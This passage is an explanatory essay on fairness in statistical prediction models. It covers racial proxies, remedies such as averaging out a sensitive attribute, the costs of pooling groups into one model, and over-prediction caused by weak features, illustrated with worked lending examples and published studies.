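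They also report that the predictions amplified the association with race, from 0.48 for recorded crime rates to 0.65 for the predictions. This association is a squared correlation, which rises when predictions leave out random noise, even if the average difference between communities stays the same. A model that explained about 74% of the variation in crime, using features that captured race completely, would produce this increase without widening the average difference.

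Not every model contains strong proxies. Yeom and colleagues also studied the Strategic Subject List, which Chicago police used to rank people by their risk of involvement in a shooting. They approximated it with a linear regression on the same eight features, using records of 290,085 people. Components with an association above about 0.04 had almost no influence on the score.

### Why not delete the proxies too?

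Yang and Dobbie reviewed eight prediction tools from American policing and criminal justice and found that none used race. Three also left out some features that correlate with it, such as education, employment or neighbourhood. But the tools that score individuals relied on criminal history or the current charge, which also correlate with race. Yang and Dobbie found no clear principle behind what was excluded.

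The Virginia Sentencing Commission found that race predicted reoffending, but omitted it from its tool because it concluded that race was "standing in" for hardships it could not measure, such as poor schools and limited job opportunities. By the omitted-variable formula, the remaining features then partly stand in for these hardships instead, to the extent that they correlate with race.

Excluding every correlated feature would solve the problem but leave little to predict with. In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), the legal scholar Talia Gillis uses simulated mortgage pricing to argue that vetting inputs fails altogether, because large data sets contain too many correlations for anyone to rule out that a model is using race. In her view, regulators should test the resulting prices and decisions instead. The two-district bank example supports her view. Its column of districts is identical whether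 the staff judged by district or by group, so an auditor cannot tell from the inputs which kind of discrimination the records contain, or how far apart the decisions will be.

### Fit with the group, then average it out

Another remedy keeps the sensitive attribute while fitting the model and neutralises it afterwards. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposed this as a way to remove proxy effects without banning contentious features such as postcodes.

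1. Fit the model with the group included, so that the weight on each permitted feature is β and not β + γδ.
2. When scoring people, give everyone the same value for group, namely the population average.

Two applicants with the same features then get the same score, whatever their group. Žliobaitė and Custers reached a similar conclusion about linear regression in their 2016 paper, *Using Sensitive Personal Data May Be Necessary for Avoiding Discrimination in Data-Driven Decision Models*. They approached the question from data protection law, which tends to treat collecting sensitive data as the danger.

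In a logistic regression, averaging the predictions for each group gives a different result from averaging the group variable before predicting. Among applicants with steady jobs, approval rates were 90% in group A and 50% in group B. Averaging the two probabilities gives 70%. Putting the average group value into the weighted sum gives 75%, because the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities is not a straight line. Zhu (2023), in *Machine Assisted Statistical Discrimination*, averages the predictions, which works for any kind of model. Each person gets a weighted average of the predictions the model would make if they belonged to each group.

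The next table shows the results of this averaging for the current variant of the bank and the three earlier ones. The direct effect is the difference between A and B within each district.

| Old bank's practice | Direct effect | Recorded gap | Gap with group deleted | Gap with group averaged out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by group alone | 24 points | 24 points | 8.6 points | 0 points |
| Same rate for both groups within each district | 0 points | 24 points | 24 points | 24 points |
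| A's rate 25 points higher within each district | 25 points | 40 points | 24 points | 15 points |
| B's rate 25 points higher within each district | −25 points | 8 points | 24 points | 33 points |

When the staff judged by group alone, the method removes all the prejudice. Every applicant then scores 50%, because the records contain no other information about whom to approve. In the third row, the method removes the direct effect of group and leaves the 15 points that come from district. North still scores 62.5% and South 37.5%, so a cut-off of 0.5 produces the same approval rates as before, 80% and 20%. Averaging out the group corrects the weights, but it changes decisions only if it moves someone's score across the cut-off.

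The last row shows that the method can widen a gap. Averaging out the group removes B's advantage within each district and leaves the full effect of district, so the gap grows to 33 points. The method aims to treat people with equal features equally, not to narrow gaps between groups.

Separating β from γ also requires enough people whose features are unusual for their group. In the bank example, the estimate of β depends on the 200 members of A in South and the 200 members of B in North. If the districts were completely segregated, district and group would be the same column, and no amount of data could separate the two coefficients.

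### What the method changed in New York

Yang and Dobbie tested the method on New York City court records from 2008 to 2013. In the published version of *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020), they analysed 264,379 cases of black and white men whom judges had released before trial. Three quarters of the cases involved black defendants. The outcome was failure to appear in court, which happened in 16% of black defendants' cases and 10% of white defendants'.

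Researchers fitted linear regressions to features like those in the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool, including age, current charge, previous convictions, previous failures to appear and average income in the county of arrest. When the model included race, it estimated that black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss court than white defendants with the same features. When race was left out, several weights shifted slightly. For example, a drunk-driving charge, which was much more common among white defendants, lowered the predicted risk by 7.2 points instead of 6.4.

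Yang and Dobbie then simulated a policy of releasing the half of defendants with the lowest predicted risk. They reasoned that biased policing distorts white defendants' records less, so they also tested a model with weights learned only from white defendants.

| Model | Black share of those released | Failures to appear among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Race included | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Race deleted | 69.5% | 8.38% |
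| Race averaged out | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Weights from white defendants only | 70.3% | 8.42% |

Yang and Dobbie emphasize the effect of averaging race out instead of only deleting it. They roughly estimate that this further step would have released 3,500 more black defendants across the city over the five years, with 76 more failures to appear. But deleting race achieved most of the change. It raised the black share by 5.9 percentage points, and averaging race out added another 0.9. If the city released 90% of defendants, averaging race out would add only 0.05 points.

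The omitted-variable formula explains why the proxy effect was so small. All the features together accounted for only 8.5% of the variation in race, so proxies carried about 0.3 points of the 3.5-point direct effect. A lender with hundreds of features could expect proxies to carry more. The study also covers only defendants whom judges released, and those they detained might have behaved differently.

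### Lost accuracy and the law

A model that ignores useful information makes more mistakes, because fitting without restrictions already finds the most accurate weights. In New York, this raised the rate of failures to appear by 0.02 percentage points, which Yang and Dobbie call economically small. The loss of accuracy could be larger elsewhere. In the bank whose staff judged by group alone, a model that uses group matches 62% of the old decisions, one that uses district matches 57%, and one with the group averaged out can do no better than a coin toss.

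In that bank, though, losing accuracy only means that the model reproduces prejudice less closely. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue more generally in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that error rates are a poor measure of the cost of fairness when the labels that define an error are biased. This argument is weaker for failure to appear, which a court observes directly, than for rearrest, which depends partly on where police patrol.

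Another objection is that γ may not measure discrimination. Perhaps the bank's staff knew how much applicants had saved but didn't record it, and approved more of group A because its members had more savings. The weight on group would then reflect savings, and averaging it out would discard a sound reason for lending. Yang and Dobbie count every effect of race as unwarranted, whether direct or through proxies. They argue that this is the mainstream legal view in America and that it avoids disputes over which proxies are acceptable.

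The legal objection is harder to answer, because the method requires the developer to use race. American courts apply strict scrutiny when government classifies people by race, so the classification must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. Yang and Dobbie note that federal lending rules bar credit-scoring systems from using race, sex and certain other factors. The research outlet IZA World of Labor (2021) reports that European states have responded to privacy law by outlawing the use of gender, age or ethnicity in models that profile jobseekers.

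Yang and Dobbie reply that their method uses race only to estimate the weights, and that two people who differ only in race always get the same prediction. They distinguish this from setting a separate cut-off for each race, which they think courts would probably reject. They cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven could not discard a promotion exam for firefighters merely because no black candidate would have been eligible for immediate promotion. Prince and Schwarcz, whom Yang and Dobbie quote, are less sure that the distinction holds. They wrote that the process "explicitly discriminates" during fitting to prevent discrimination later.

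When Yang and Dobbie wrote in 2020, there was no precedent applying these principles to predictive algorithms, and the Supreme Court still allowed some use of race in university admissions. In 2023 the Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. That case did not concern statistical models, but it makes courts less likely to view the method favorably. In Europe, by contrast, the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems process data on ethnic origin where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

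Pennsylvania's sentencing commission had already tried something close to the method. It left race and county out of the risk scale it was developing, but controlled for both when it estimated the effects of the other factors. Yang and Dobbie mention this in a footnote, although they write elsewhere that they know of nobody who uses the method.

### When a proxy is also a good predictor

Averaging out the group does not change β. If the old staff judged everyone by district and district does predict repayment, then γ is zero, the method changes nothing and the whole gap of 24 points remains. People will disagree about whether that gap is justified.

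Anyone who wants to remove it as well must adjust for the features themselves. Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, divide the disparity in a linear model's predictions into four parts:

- the direct effect of the sensitive attribute
- the effect of groups having different average features
- an interaction, which is negative when those two effects pull in opposite directions
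- a difference in how widely the predictions spread within each group

At the bank that favoured B within each district, the district effect put A ahead by 33 points and the direct effect put B ahead by 25. The two effects partly cancel, so an auditor who looked only at the net gap of 8 points would miss both.

Tierny and colleagues then derive the most accurate linear model that removes all four parts. It measures how far each person's score lies from their own group's average, in units of that group's spread, and places the result on a common scale. A setting controls how much of the disparity to keep. They point out that an earlier method by Chzhen and Schreuder (2022) doesn't account for indirect bias because it assumes that features are unrelated to group.

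This correction gives different scores to people with identical files. In the bank that judged by district, it would lower the score of an A applicant from North from 70% to 58% and raise that of a B applicant from North to 82%. In South, A would score 18% and B 42%. Each group now averages 50%, but a cut-off of 50% still approves everyone from North and nobody from South. Tierny and colleagues guarantee equal distributions of scores, and therefore equal selection rates, only for features that follow a bell curve within each group, which a yes-or-no feature like district does not.

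As a compromise, Yeom and colleagues let an auditor exempt one feature that has a good justification, such as plausibly causing the outcome. The test then allows a proxy if it stops being one when the exempt feature is removed, and if its association with the sensitive attribute is not much stronger than the exempt feature's. For the Chicago list, they exempted gang membership, which plausibly causes involvement in shootings and was the feature most closely associated with race. Every remaining component had an association with race below 0.033, so most of the proxy use came from that one feature. In the data on American communities, exempting one feature explained almost none of the proxy use.

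The test cannot determine which features deserve an exemption. Hellman (2020), in *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, proposes asking why a sensitive attribute predicts a trait. If the likely reason is past injustice, she argues, courts should presume that using the attribute is unlawful, because using it would compound the injustice. Her argument concerns explicit classification by sex, but we can ask the same question about a proxy. If people in South repay less often because banks refused their parents mortgages, district is an accurate predictor, but using it adds to the harm those refusals caused. If they repay less often because the local factory closed last year, Hellman's objection does not apply, even though the model may give district the same weight.

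## What goes wrong when one set of weights serves two groups?

In the bank examples so far, a feature that raised the odds of approval in one group raised them about as much in the other. A pooled model, which is fitted to all groups together, relies on this because it has a single weight for each feature. If a feature predicts the outcome well in one group and poorly in the other, the weight is a compromise, and the group with more records has more influence on it.

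### A credit history that matters in only one group

Another hypothetical bank has repayment records for 1,000 past borrowers. The only feature is whether a borrower had a credit history when applying. In group A, borrowers with a history repaid twice as often as those without one, but in group B both repaid at the same rate, perhaps because many members had recently moved from abroad, where they had good credit records.

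| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a history | 450 people, 360 repaid (80%) | 20 people, 12 repaid (60%) | 79% |
| Without a history | 450 people, 180 repaid (40%) | 80 people, 48 repaid (60%) | 43% |
| Everyone | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Both groups repay at the same rate, and the labels are accurate. A pooled logistic regression predicts a 79% chance of repaying for everyone with a history and 43% for everyone without one. With a cut-off of 0.5, it approves 50% of group A and 20% of group B, a gap of 30 percentage points that is not present in the labels.

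The weight on credit history would be about 1.8 in a model trained on group A alone and zero in one trained on group B alone. The pooled weight is 1.6 because 90% of the records come from A. If B made up more than about 38% of the borrowers, the pooled repayment rate for people without a history would rise above 50%, and the model would approve everybody at the same cut-off.

The model refuses 48 of the 60 people in group B who repaid (80%), compared with 180 of the 540 in group A (33%). Its decisions are right for 70% of group A but 44% of group B, which is below the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

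Even the average probabilities are wrong, at 61% for A and 50% for B, although 60% of each group repaid. Fitting makes the errors cancel out over all 1,000 people. Because B has a ninth as many members as A, its average error is nine times as large. Fu, Liang and Zhang (2021), in *Model Mis-specification and Algorithmic Bias*, prove a similar result for linear regression. Leaving out a relevant feature keeps the average error at zero for the whole population, but usually pushes the two groups' average errors in opposite directions, even when the data contain no sampling or labelling errors. A model with the right form and all the relevant features has no such errors, even if those features are correlated with group.

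### Would a decision tree do better?

A decision tree sorts people by yes-or-no questions, then assigns everyone with the same answers the average outcome recorded for them. If credit history is the only feature, there is only one question to ask, so the tree produces the same 79% and 43%. Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations. Dropping one of two features raised the gap between the groups' average errors in a logistic regression from about 0.001 to 0.36. A random forest, which averages many trees, also went from almost no gap to a large one.

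The two kinds of model differ once group membership is an input. A tree can split on group first and credit history second, so it can fit all four repayment rates. A logistic regression adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of everyone in group A, but it still applies one weight to credit history for both groups.

| Model | A, with and without a history | B, with and without a history | Approved, A and B |
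|---|---|---|---|
| History only, either kind of model | 79% and 43% | 79% and 43% | 50% and 20% |
| History and group, logistic regression | 79% and 41% | 86% and 54% | 50% and 100% |
| History and group, tree | 80% and 40% | 60% and 60% | 50% and 100% |

In the second row, each group's average is correct, but the model still treats a history as valuable in group B. To correct this, the developer has to add an interaction term, a feature that multiplies two others together. With x = 1 for people with a history and a = 1 for members of group A, the fitted model becomes

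ln(p / (1 − p)) = 0.41 + 0·x − 0.81·a + 1.79·x·a

A history now adds 1.79 to the log-odds in group A and nothing in group B, and the probabilities match those of the tree.

Correct probabilities still leave a gap in approvals. Everyone in B has a 60% chance of repaying, so all of B passes the cut-off, but only half of A does. The gap is now 50 points in B's favour. Accuracy improves, however, rising from 44% to 60% in group B and staying at 70% in group A.

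The bank may not know which group an applicant belongs to, or may not be allowed to use that information. Suppose it does know who arrived in the country in the past five years. These recent arrivals make up 75 of the 100 people in B and 90 of the 900 in A, and they are as likely to have a credit history as the rest of their group. Of the 105 recent arrivals without a history, 54 repaid, or 51%. A decision tree that uses both recent arrival and credit history predicts this rate and approves them, which raises approvals to 80% of B and 55% of A. A logistic regression with the same two features but no interaction term predicts a 47% chance of repayment and rejects them, so approvals stay at 20% of B and 50% of A.

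Both models have the same information, so the fixed weights themselves cause harm here. Recent arrival is also a proxy for group B, so a bank that deleted every proxy would remove the one feature that lets a flexible model judge most of B correctly.

### The most that pooling can cost

*Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) describes an extreme case in which a feature predicts perfectly in both groups but in opposite directions. A positive value means yes in the majority and no in the minority. The most accurate linear classifier that ignores group is then right about everyone in the majority and wrong about everyone in the minority. Adding a group indicator doesn't help much, because a single linear classifier still can't do better than chance in both groups.

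They define the cost of coupling for a type of model as

largest value, over all populations, of (lowest loss with one model − lowest loss with a separate model for each group)

where loss is the average penalty for errors. They prove that this cost is at least 1/4 for linear regression, for linear classifiers and for decision trees of limited size, and note that the proof extends easily to logistic regression. For linear classifiers, the loss is the share of wrong decisions, so in some populations separate models make at least 25 fewer mistakes per 100 people.

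This worst case shows that trees can have this problem too, but not how much pooling hurts a typical lender. A tree of unlimited size can split on group and then fit each group separately, but a small tree may not have enough splits to fit both groups well.

### Comparing pooled and separate models

Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, measured the effect of pooling on real models. They trained a separate model for each group and recorded the difference in accuracy, then trained one model on everybody and recorded the difference again. Dividing the second difference by the first gives an amplification factor. For the bank with credit histories, the accuracy gap is 70 − 60 = 10 points with separate models and 70 − 44 = 26 points with a pooled model, so the factor is 2.6.

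Unlike the bank example, the experiments used groups of equal size, so any amplification could not have come from one group outnumbering the other. In most of them, the groups were artificial and built from image categories. For example, it was easy to tell flowers from aquatic mammals but hard to tell medium-sized mammals from carnivores. Across 30 such pairings, ResNet-18, a standard image network, had an amplification factor of 1.19. LeNet, a much simpler network, had a factor of 0.84, but it may have narrowed the gap only because it did poorly on everything.

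They also trained ResNet-18 to guess age from photographs of faces, with the same number of pictures and the same mix of ages for each race label. It was least accurate on faces that annotators had labelled as black. The gap between this group and all but one of the others was wider under the pooled model than under separate models. The gaps between white-labelled faces and other groups were narrower. In a further test, closer to logistic regression, they trained only a single layer of weights on features from an existing network to recognise household objects in pictures from homes with different incomes. Pooling widened the gap between the poorest quarter of homes and each of the other quarters, although here the mix of objects varied between income groups.

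Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, work out mathematically when this happens. They assume two groups whose features follow bell curves. Each group has its own true weights, its own spread of features and its own amount of noise in the labels. The model is ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They measure amplification as

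|R₂(f) − R₁(f)| / |R₂(f₂) − R₁(f₁)|

where f is the pooled model, f₁ and f₂ are the separate models, and R₁ and R₂ are the average squared errors in groups 1 and 2. A ratio above 1 means that pooling widens the error gap. The theory correctly predicts the main finding of Bell and Sagun, that pooling can do so even when the groups are the same size and no feature is misleadingly linked to group.

For plain ridge regression, Subramonian and colleagues plot a case in which the two groups are the same size and have equally noisy labels, the penalty is almost zero, and group 1's features have twice the variance of group 2's. The ratio was above 1 for every number of features they tried. It was highest when the number of features equaled the number of records, and also when it was far smaller, as at a bank with a short scorecard and many past records.

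More data can increase the ratio of the pooled model's error gap to the gap between separate models. With unlimited data, each separate model finds its own group's true weights and makes no avoidable errors, so the gap between the separate models is zero. The pooled weights end up a third of the way from group 1's true weights to group 2's, because group 1's features have twice the variance and so count twice as much in the fit. If the squared distance between the two sets of true weights is 1, the pooled model's average squared error is 2 × (1/3)² = 2/9 in group 1 and 1 × (2/3)² = 4/9 in group 2. More data doesn't remove this gap of 2/9, but it brings the gap between separate models close to zero, so the ratio becomes enormous. A high ratio can therefore mean that separate models would have nearly equal errors, not that the pooled model's gap is large.

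Subramonian and colleagues then added a layer of random weights before the regression, which let them vary the model's size and roughly imitate a simple neural network. With about three features for every four records, they generally found that models with more parameters than records widened the error gap and smaller ones narrowed it. A strong penalty kept the ratio near 1 at any size. As they weakened the penalty, the ratio rose in large models and fell in small ones, then levelled off. In models with about as many parameters as records, the ratio first fell below 1 and then rose above it, so an intermediate penalty may be best.

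In this theory, a weaker penalty represents longer training, so stopping early should also keep the ratio near 1. But Bell and Sagun found that their factor for ResNet-18 peaked at around 1.2 early in training and then fell to just above 1, which suggests that stopping early can make amplification worse. They also found that a penalty on large weights barely changed the factor, and that widening the network brought it down towards 1. The theory's simplified network has no nonlinear activations, which may explain some of the disagreement. To find out how these choices affect amplification, a developer has to train the separate models and compare.

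Pooling can also help the group with worse data. In a test with coloured digits, Subramonian and colleagues gave 5% of red digits and 25% of green ones the wrong label. Networks trained separately on each colour had very different error rates, but a network trained on both did about equally well on each, because the green digits benefited from the cleaner labels of the red ones. The same rule linked shape to label in both groups, so the pooled model could fit both without a trade-off.

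Both studies measure gaps in error rather than gaps in selection rates, and one can shrink while the other grows. At the bank with credit histories, replacing the pooled model with separate ones reduces the accuracy gap from 26 points to 10, but the approval gap grows from 30 points in A's favour to 50 points in B's.

### When a simpler model creates inequity

A bank might also cause trouble by dropping features to keep its model easy to explain. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, argue that this harms a disadvantaged group, under three assumptions:

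- Once all the features are known, group makes no difference to an applicant's true value.
- The disadvantaged group, D, is scarcer at every higher level of value. Formally, if applicants with features x are worth more than those with features x′, the ratio of A's members to D's is higher at x than at x′.
- A simple model fixes some features, ignores the rest, and gives everyone who matches on the fixed ones their average value. Small decision trees and models that drop variables work this way.

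The paper's example is a college that stops reading admissions essays. Suppose it has 500 applicants from each group and wants people with both strong grades and strong essays. In group A, 90% have strong grades and 80% have strong essays, independently of each other. In group D, the shares are 10% and 20%. The college ranks by grades alone, so its top tier contains 450 applicants from A, of whom 360 also have strong essays, and 50 from D, of whom 10 do.

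The college could improve both quality and equity by moving the 10 applicants from D with strong grades and essays to the front of the top tier. The first places would then go to better applicants, and more of those places would go to group D. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove in their first theorem that a ranking like this exists for every simple model that meets their assumptions. It does at least as well on both quality and equity however many applicants the college admits, and strictly better on both for at least one number of admissions.

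Their second theorem concerns the incentive to use group membership. A college that cares only about quality has no reason to consider group if it can see applicants' essays. If it can't, it can admit better students by ranking A above D among people with equal grades, because 80% of the A applicants with strong grades have strong essays, compared with 20% of the D applicants. Kleinberg and Mullainathan connect this to a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. Racial disparities in callbacks grew after the laws took effect, possibly because employers started using race to guess who had a record.

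The first theorem is limited because its better ranking uses group membership. If the college reads everyone's essays but ignores group, and admits the 370 applicants with both strong grades and strong essays, only 10 of them (2.7%) come from D. Filling the same 370 places at random from applicants with strong grades would give D about 10% of them. Making a model more complex without using group membership can therefore raise quality and reduce equity. The theorem is also about dropping features, not about the weighted sum in a logistic regression that keeps them all.

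The results also depend on their assumptions. At the bank with credit histories, where using group helps B, the two groups repay equally often overall, but repayment rates differ by group among people with the same history. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a similar counterexample, in which D has a lower average value overall but a higher average among people with the same value of the first feature. They leave open exactly how much disadvantage their results require.

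### Separate models, small samples and the law

A separate model for each group removes the compromise, but each model then has less data. Group B at the bank has only 20 people with a credit history. If their true repayment rate is 60%, there is about a one in four chance that 10 or fewer of the 20 repaid. A separate model would then estimate their probability of repaying at 50% or less, and the bank would refuse every future applicant from B with a history. More features make the problem worse, because the model has to estimate more weights from the same small group.

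One way to address this is to train the small group's model on both groups' records but give the large group's records less weight. Dwork and colleagues fit group B's model to all the data, counting each record from A as only a fraction θ of a record from B. Setting θ = 0 gives a separate model, and θ = 1 gives the pooled one. With θ = 0.1, the bank's estimate for people in B without a history is (48 + 18) / (80 + 45), or 53%, so it approves them. Above θ = 0.18, the estimate falls below 50%. The best value depends on how much the groups differ and how many records the small group has, and a developer can choose it by testing on records kept out of training. Dwork and colleagues tested the method on 47 public data sets, using the first yes-or-no feature as a stand-in for a sensitive attribute. It improved results on many of them and worsened results much less often.

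If the bank has to keep a single model, it can give the small group's records more weight. Bell and Sagun did this with the face pictures. Doubling the weight of black-labelled faces narrowed the accuracy gap, and adding about 60% more pictures of them narrowed it further. At the bank, doubling group B's weight raises the score of people without a history only from 43% to 45%. The weight has to exceed 5.6 before the score passes 50%, and the model then approves everyone. Accuracy rises from 44% to 60% in group B but falls from 70% to 60% in group A.

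Separate models, down-weighted records and interaction terms with group all give different scores to people from different groups whose files are identical. Dwork and colleagues note that in some jurisdictions this is illegal for certain decisions, such as hiring, even if only the weights differ between groups. They also point out that group membership may be hard to establish, and that nobody knows how finely to divide people who belong to several groups.

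Averaging out the group gives equal scores to people with identical files, but it doesn't solve the problem. At the bank, it produces scores of 78% for people with a credit history and 42% for those without, which lead to the same decisions as the pooled model. An interaction between credit history and a permitted feature, such as recent arrival, avoids using group directly, but it too depends on small numbers. The tree approved recent arrivals without a history because 54 of 105 had repaid. If two fewer had repaid, it would have refused them all.

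## Can training give weak features too much weight?

The banks in the earlier examples had only a few features and enough records to fit a weight to each. Other models have thousands of features and about a hundred records. Leino and colleagues used their formula to show that even the best possible classifier can over-predict the more common outcome. They also found a kind of over-prediction that better training can avoid, which can occur even when half the labels are yes and half are no.

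One example is a model that guesses gender from photographs of faces. Long hair, eyeliner, purses, smiles and necklaces are each slightly more common in pictures of women, while only a few features, such as neckties and moustaches, point to men. If training gives each of these weak features too much weight, their combined effect makes the model guess "woman" too often.

### An experiment with artificial data

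To study this, Leino and colleagues generated data with equal numbers of yes- and no-cases. One strong feature averages 1 in yes-cases and 0 in no-cases, and a second strong feature has the reverse averages. The other features are weak because they vary much more from case to case, though they have the same averages as the first strong feature. For data like these, the best weight for a feature is its average in yes-cases minus its average in no-cases, divided by its variance. A weak feature with a variance of 10 should therefore get a tenth of the weight of a strong feature with a variance of 1.

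The researchers trained logistic regressions on 100, 500 or 1,000 cases and averaged the results over 100 runs. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which corrects the weights after each case instead of after a full pass through the data. The more weak features there were, the more often the model predicted yes. With 256 weak features, the model over-predicted yes only when those features were noisy enough, and the larger the training set, the more noise it took. Training gave the weak features too much weight, but the excess shrank as the number of cases grew.

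This doesn't quite prove that a shortage of data is the cause. SGD makes ten times as many corrections in a pass through 1,000 cases as in a pass through 100, so more data also means more training unless the analyst reduces the number of passes.

### What happens in the first step

One of their artificial data sets had the two strong features and 1,000 weak ones with a variance of 3. Over-prediction can start with a single correction to the weights, averaged over all cases. All the weights begin at zero, so every case gets a probability of 50%. The correction then moves each weight in proportion to the difference between its feature's averages in the two classes. That difference is 1 in size for all 1,002 features, so a weak feature gets as much weight as a strong one when it should get a third as much. The intercept stays at zero because the errors on yes-cases and no-cases cancel out.

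If one weight counts as one unit, the average score is now 1,001 for yes-cases and −1 for no-cases, with a standard deviation of about 55 in each class. A cut-off of 0.5 corresponds to a score of zero. Nearly all the yes-cases score above zero, but so do 49% of the no-cases. The model therefore predicts yes for 75% of cases and is right about 75% of the time. Leino and colleagues report 74% and 75% for their trained model, though the close match may be partly luck because they trained it for more than one step.

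The same weights would classify nearly every case correctly if the intercept were −500, which would put the cutoff halfway between the two averages. Much of the problem in this example is therefore that training has not yet moved the intercept far enough to match the weights. Analysts often subtract each feature's average before training, which moves the halfway point to zero. The two classes are then symmetric around zero, and the over-prediction disappears on average. Leino and colleagues do not mention doing this, so it is unclear how much of the effect on their real data would remain if they did.

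### Removing weak features from real models

They tested two remedies. When more features point towards one class than the other, the first removes the least influential features from the larger group until the two groups are equal in number. The second, which usually worked better, keeps only the features that raise the score most and those that lower it most, and sets all other weights to zero. A search chooses how many to keep on each side to minimise over-prediction without reducing accuracy on the training data.

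For comparison, they tried an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and drives many weights to exactly zero. The table shows over-prediction in percentage points, then accuracy on test data.

| Data set | Features and cases | Original model | Weak features removed | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 5,966 and 102 | 47.3, 52.7% | 9.8, 90.2% | 28.1, 71.3% |
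| Smokers | 19,993 and 187 | 47.4, 50.0% | 8.0, 59.0% | 33.0, 51.2% |
| Colon | 2,000 and 62 | 23.1, 58.5% | 22.6, 58.7% | 35.5, 64.5% |
| Glioma | 22,283 and 85 | 17.4, 76.3% | 12.2, 76.7% | 17.0, 75.4% |
| Arcene | 10,000 and 200 | 2.7, 68.9% | 1.2, 74.2% | 1.7, 69.4% |
| PC/Mac | 1,943 and 3,289 | 1.6, 89.0% | 1.4, 88.0% | 1.6, 89.0% |
| Micromass | 1,300 and 571 | 0.7, 98.4% | 0.7, 98.4% | 0.7, 98.4% |
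| Artificial | 1,002 and 100 | 24.1, 74.9% | 23.6, 74.8% | 5.7, 71.4% |

The prostate result is the most striking, but the paper gives two figures for the original accuracy, 52.7% in its table and 57.7% in its text. Only the first is possible. A model that over-predicts a class by 47.3 points must be wrong about at least 47.3% of cases, so its accuracy cannot exceed 52.7%. (For the same reason, the 9.8 points of over-prediction after the remedy must be right, and not the 10.0 in Leino and colleagues' preprint.)

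On the smokers data, removing weak features eliminated most of the over-prediction, but the model was still only 59% accurate, compared with 52% for always guessing the larger class.

The L1 penalty had mixed results. It worked best on the artificial data, though it lowered accuracy somewhat, and it helped with the prostate and smokers data. On the colon data it increased over-prediction by about half, to 35.5 points, while raising accuracy to 64.5%. A model that predicted the larger class for everybody would get the same figures, because the larger class makes up 64.5% of the data and the smaller one 35.5%, so the penalty had apparently removed all the useful weights.

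The balance of features between the two classes doesn't explain the results on real data well. PC/Mac was the most lopsided real data set, with 61% of its features pointing towards the larger class, yet the model over-predicted that class by only 1.6 points. In the prostate data, only 44% of features pointed towards the larger class, which should have made the model under-predict it instead. That result would fit the theory if the table gives only the size of the error, not its direction. The real data sets are also small, and none concerns lending or criminal justice.

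### Is the linear model to blame?

In an appendix, Leino and colleagues fitted linear models to the artificial data in different ways. Logistic regression trained by SGD consistently over-predicted yes, and did so more as they added weak features. The effect was weaker and less consistent with L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the penalty to choose better steps. A support vector machine, a linear classifier that maximises the margin between the classes, showed the same over-prediction when trained by SGD but little when trained by sequential minimal optimisation. Three other penalties for errors gave nearly the same results under SGD.

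All these models score cases by a weighted sum, so linearity can't explain why some over-predicted much more than others. The fitting procedure matters here because, with more features than cases, some weighted sum will usually fit every training label perfectly. Scaling up those weights then always lowers the total penalty, so the penalty has no minimum, and the final weights depend on the fitting method and when it stops.

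When a scorecard has a dozen features and thousands of records, its training loss normally has a lowest point, and any method that runs long enough will reach it. scikit-learn's standard logistic regression tool uses L-BFGS by default, but Leino and colleagues used the library's separate SGD tool.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared training methods for image models and found that the best one depended on the data set. In some tests, the models trained by SGD had both higher accuracy and smaller accuracy gaps between groups.

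### From over-predicting a class to widening a gap

Subramonian and colleagues cite Leino and colleagues' paper as evidence that models overestimate weak features for minority groups, but the paper's measure does not take social groups into account. Over-predicting a class can widen or narrow a gap between groups.

Suppose a bank's staff approved 60% of group A and 40% of group B. A poorly trained model approves everyone the staff approved, plus half of the people they refused in each group. The staff refused a larger share of B, so B's approval rate rises more, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10.

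Now suppose the weak features, such as a landline number or an old current account, are more common in group A. The model wrongly approves 80% of A's refused applicants but only 30% of B's. It still approves 75% of all applicants, but the gap in approval rates between the groups grows to 34 points.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff decisions | 60% | 40% | 50% | 20 points |
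| Mistakes unrelated to group | 80% | 70% | 75% | 10 points |
| Mistakes that follow group | 92% | 58% | 75% | 34 points |

The gap widens when a larger share of applicants are wrongly approved in the group that was already ahead than in the other group. Wang and colleagues suggest this could happen in automated marking if a model treats phrases typical of high-scoring pupils who are not learning English as signs of scientific knowledge, and so gives pupils in that group undeserved passes.

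Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, trained a neural network to predict income from American census data and tracked its accuracy on high-income women, who made up 3% of the training cases. After overall accuracy reached 90%, the network needed about four times as much additional training to reach 90% accuracy on these women. Stopping when overall accuracy reached 90% would have left the model mistaking more of them for low earners, and so predicting high incomes less often for women as a whole.

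The delay occurs because majority cases dominate each correction. Preliminary experiments with boosted decision trees showed a similar delay, so it is not limited to linear models or to gradient descent on neural networks. In tests on images, larger networks caught up sooner but still needed extra training.

However, extra training can help different groups at different stages. *Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) derives equations for how a linear classifier's errors in two groups change during SGD. In one example, the classifier first favoured a group with three quarters of the data, then a smaller group whose features varied more, and finally shifted back towards the larger group. These results are about errors, so they don't directly show what happens to selection rates.

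### How a penalty moves weight onto proxies

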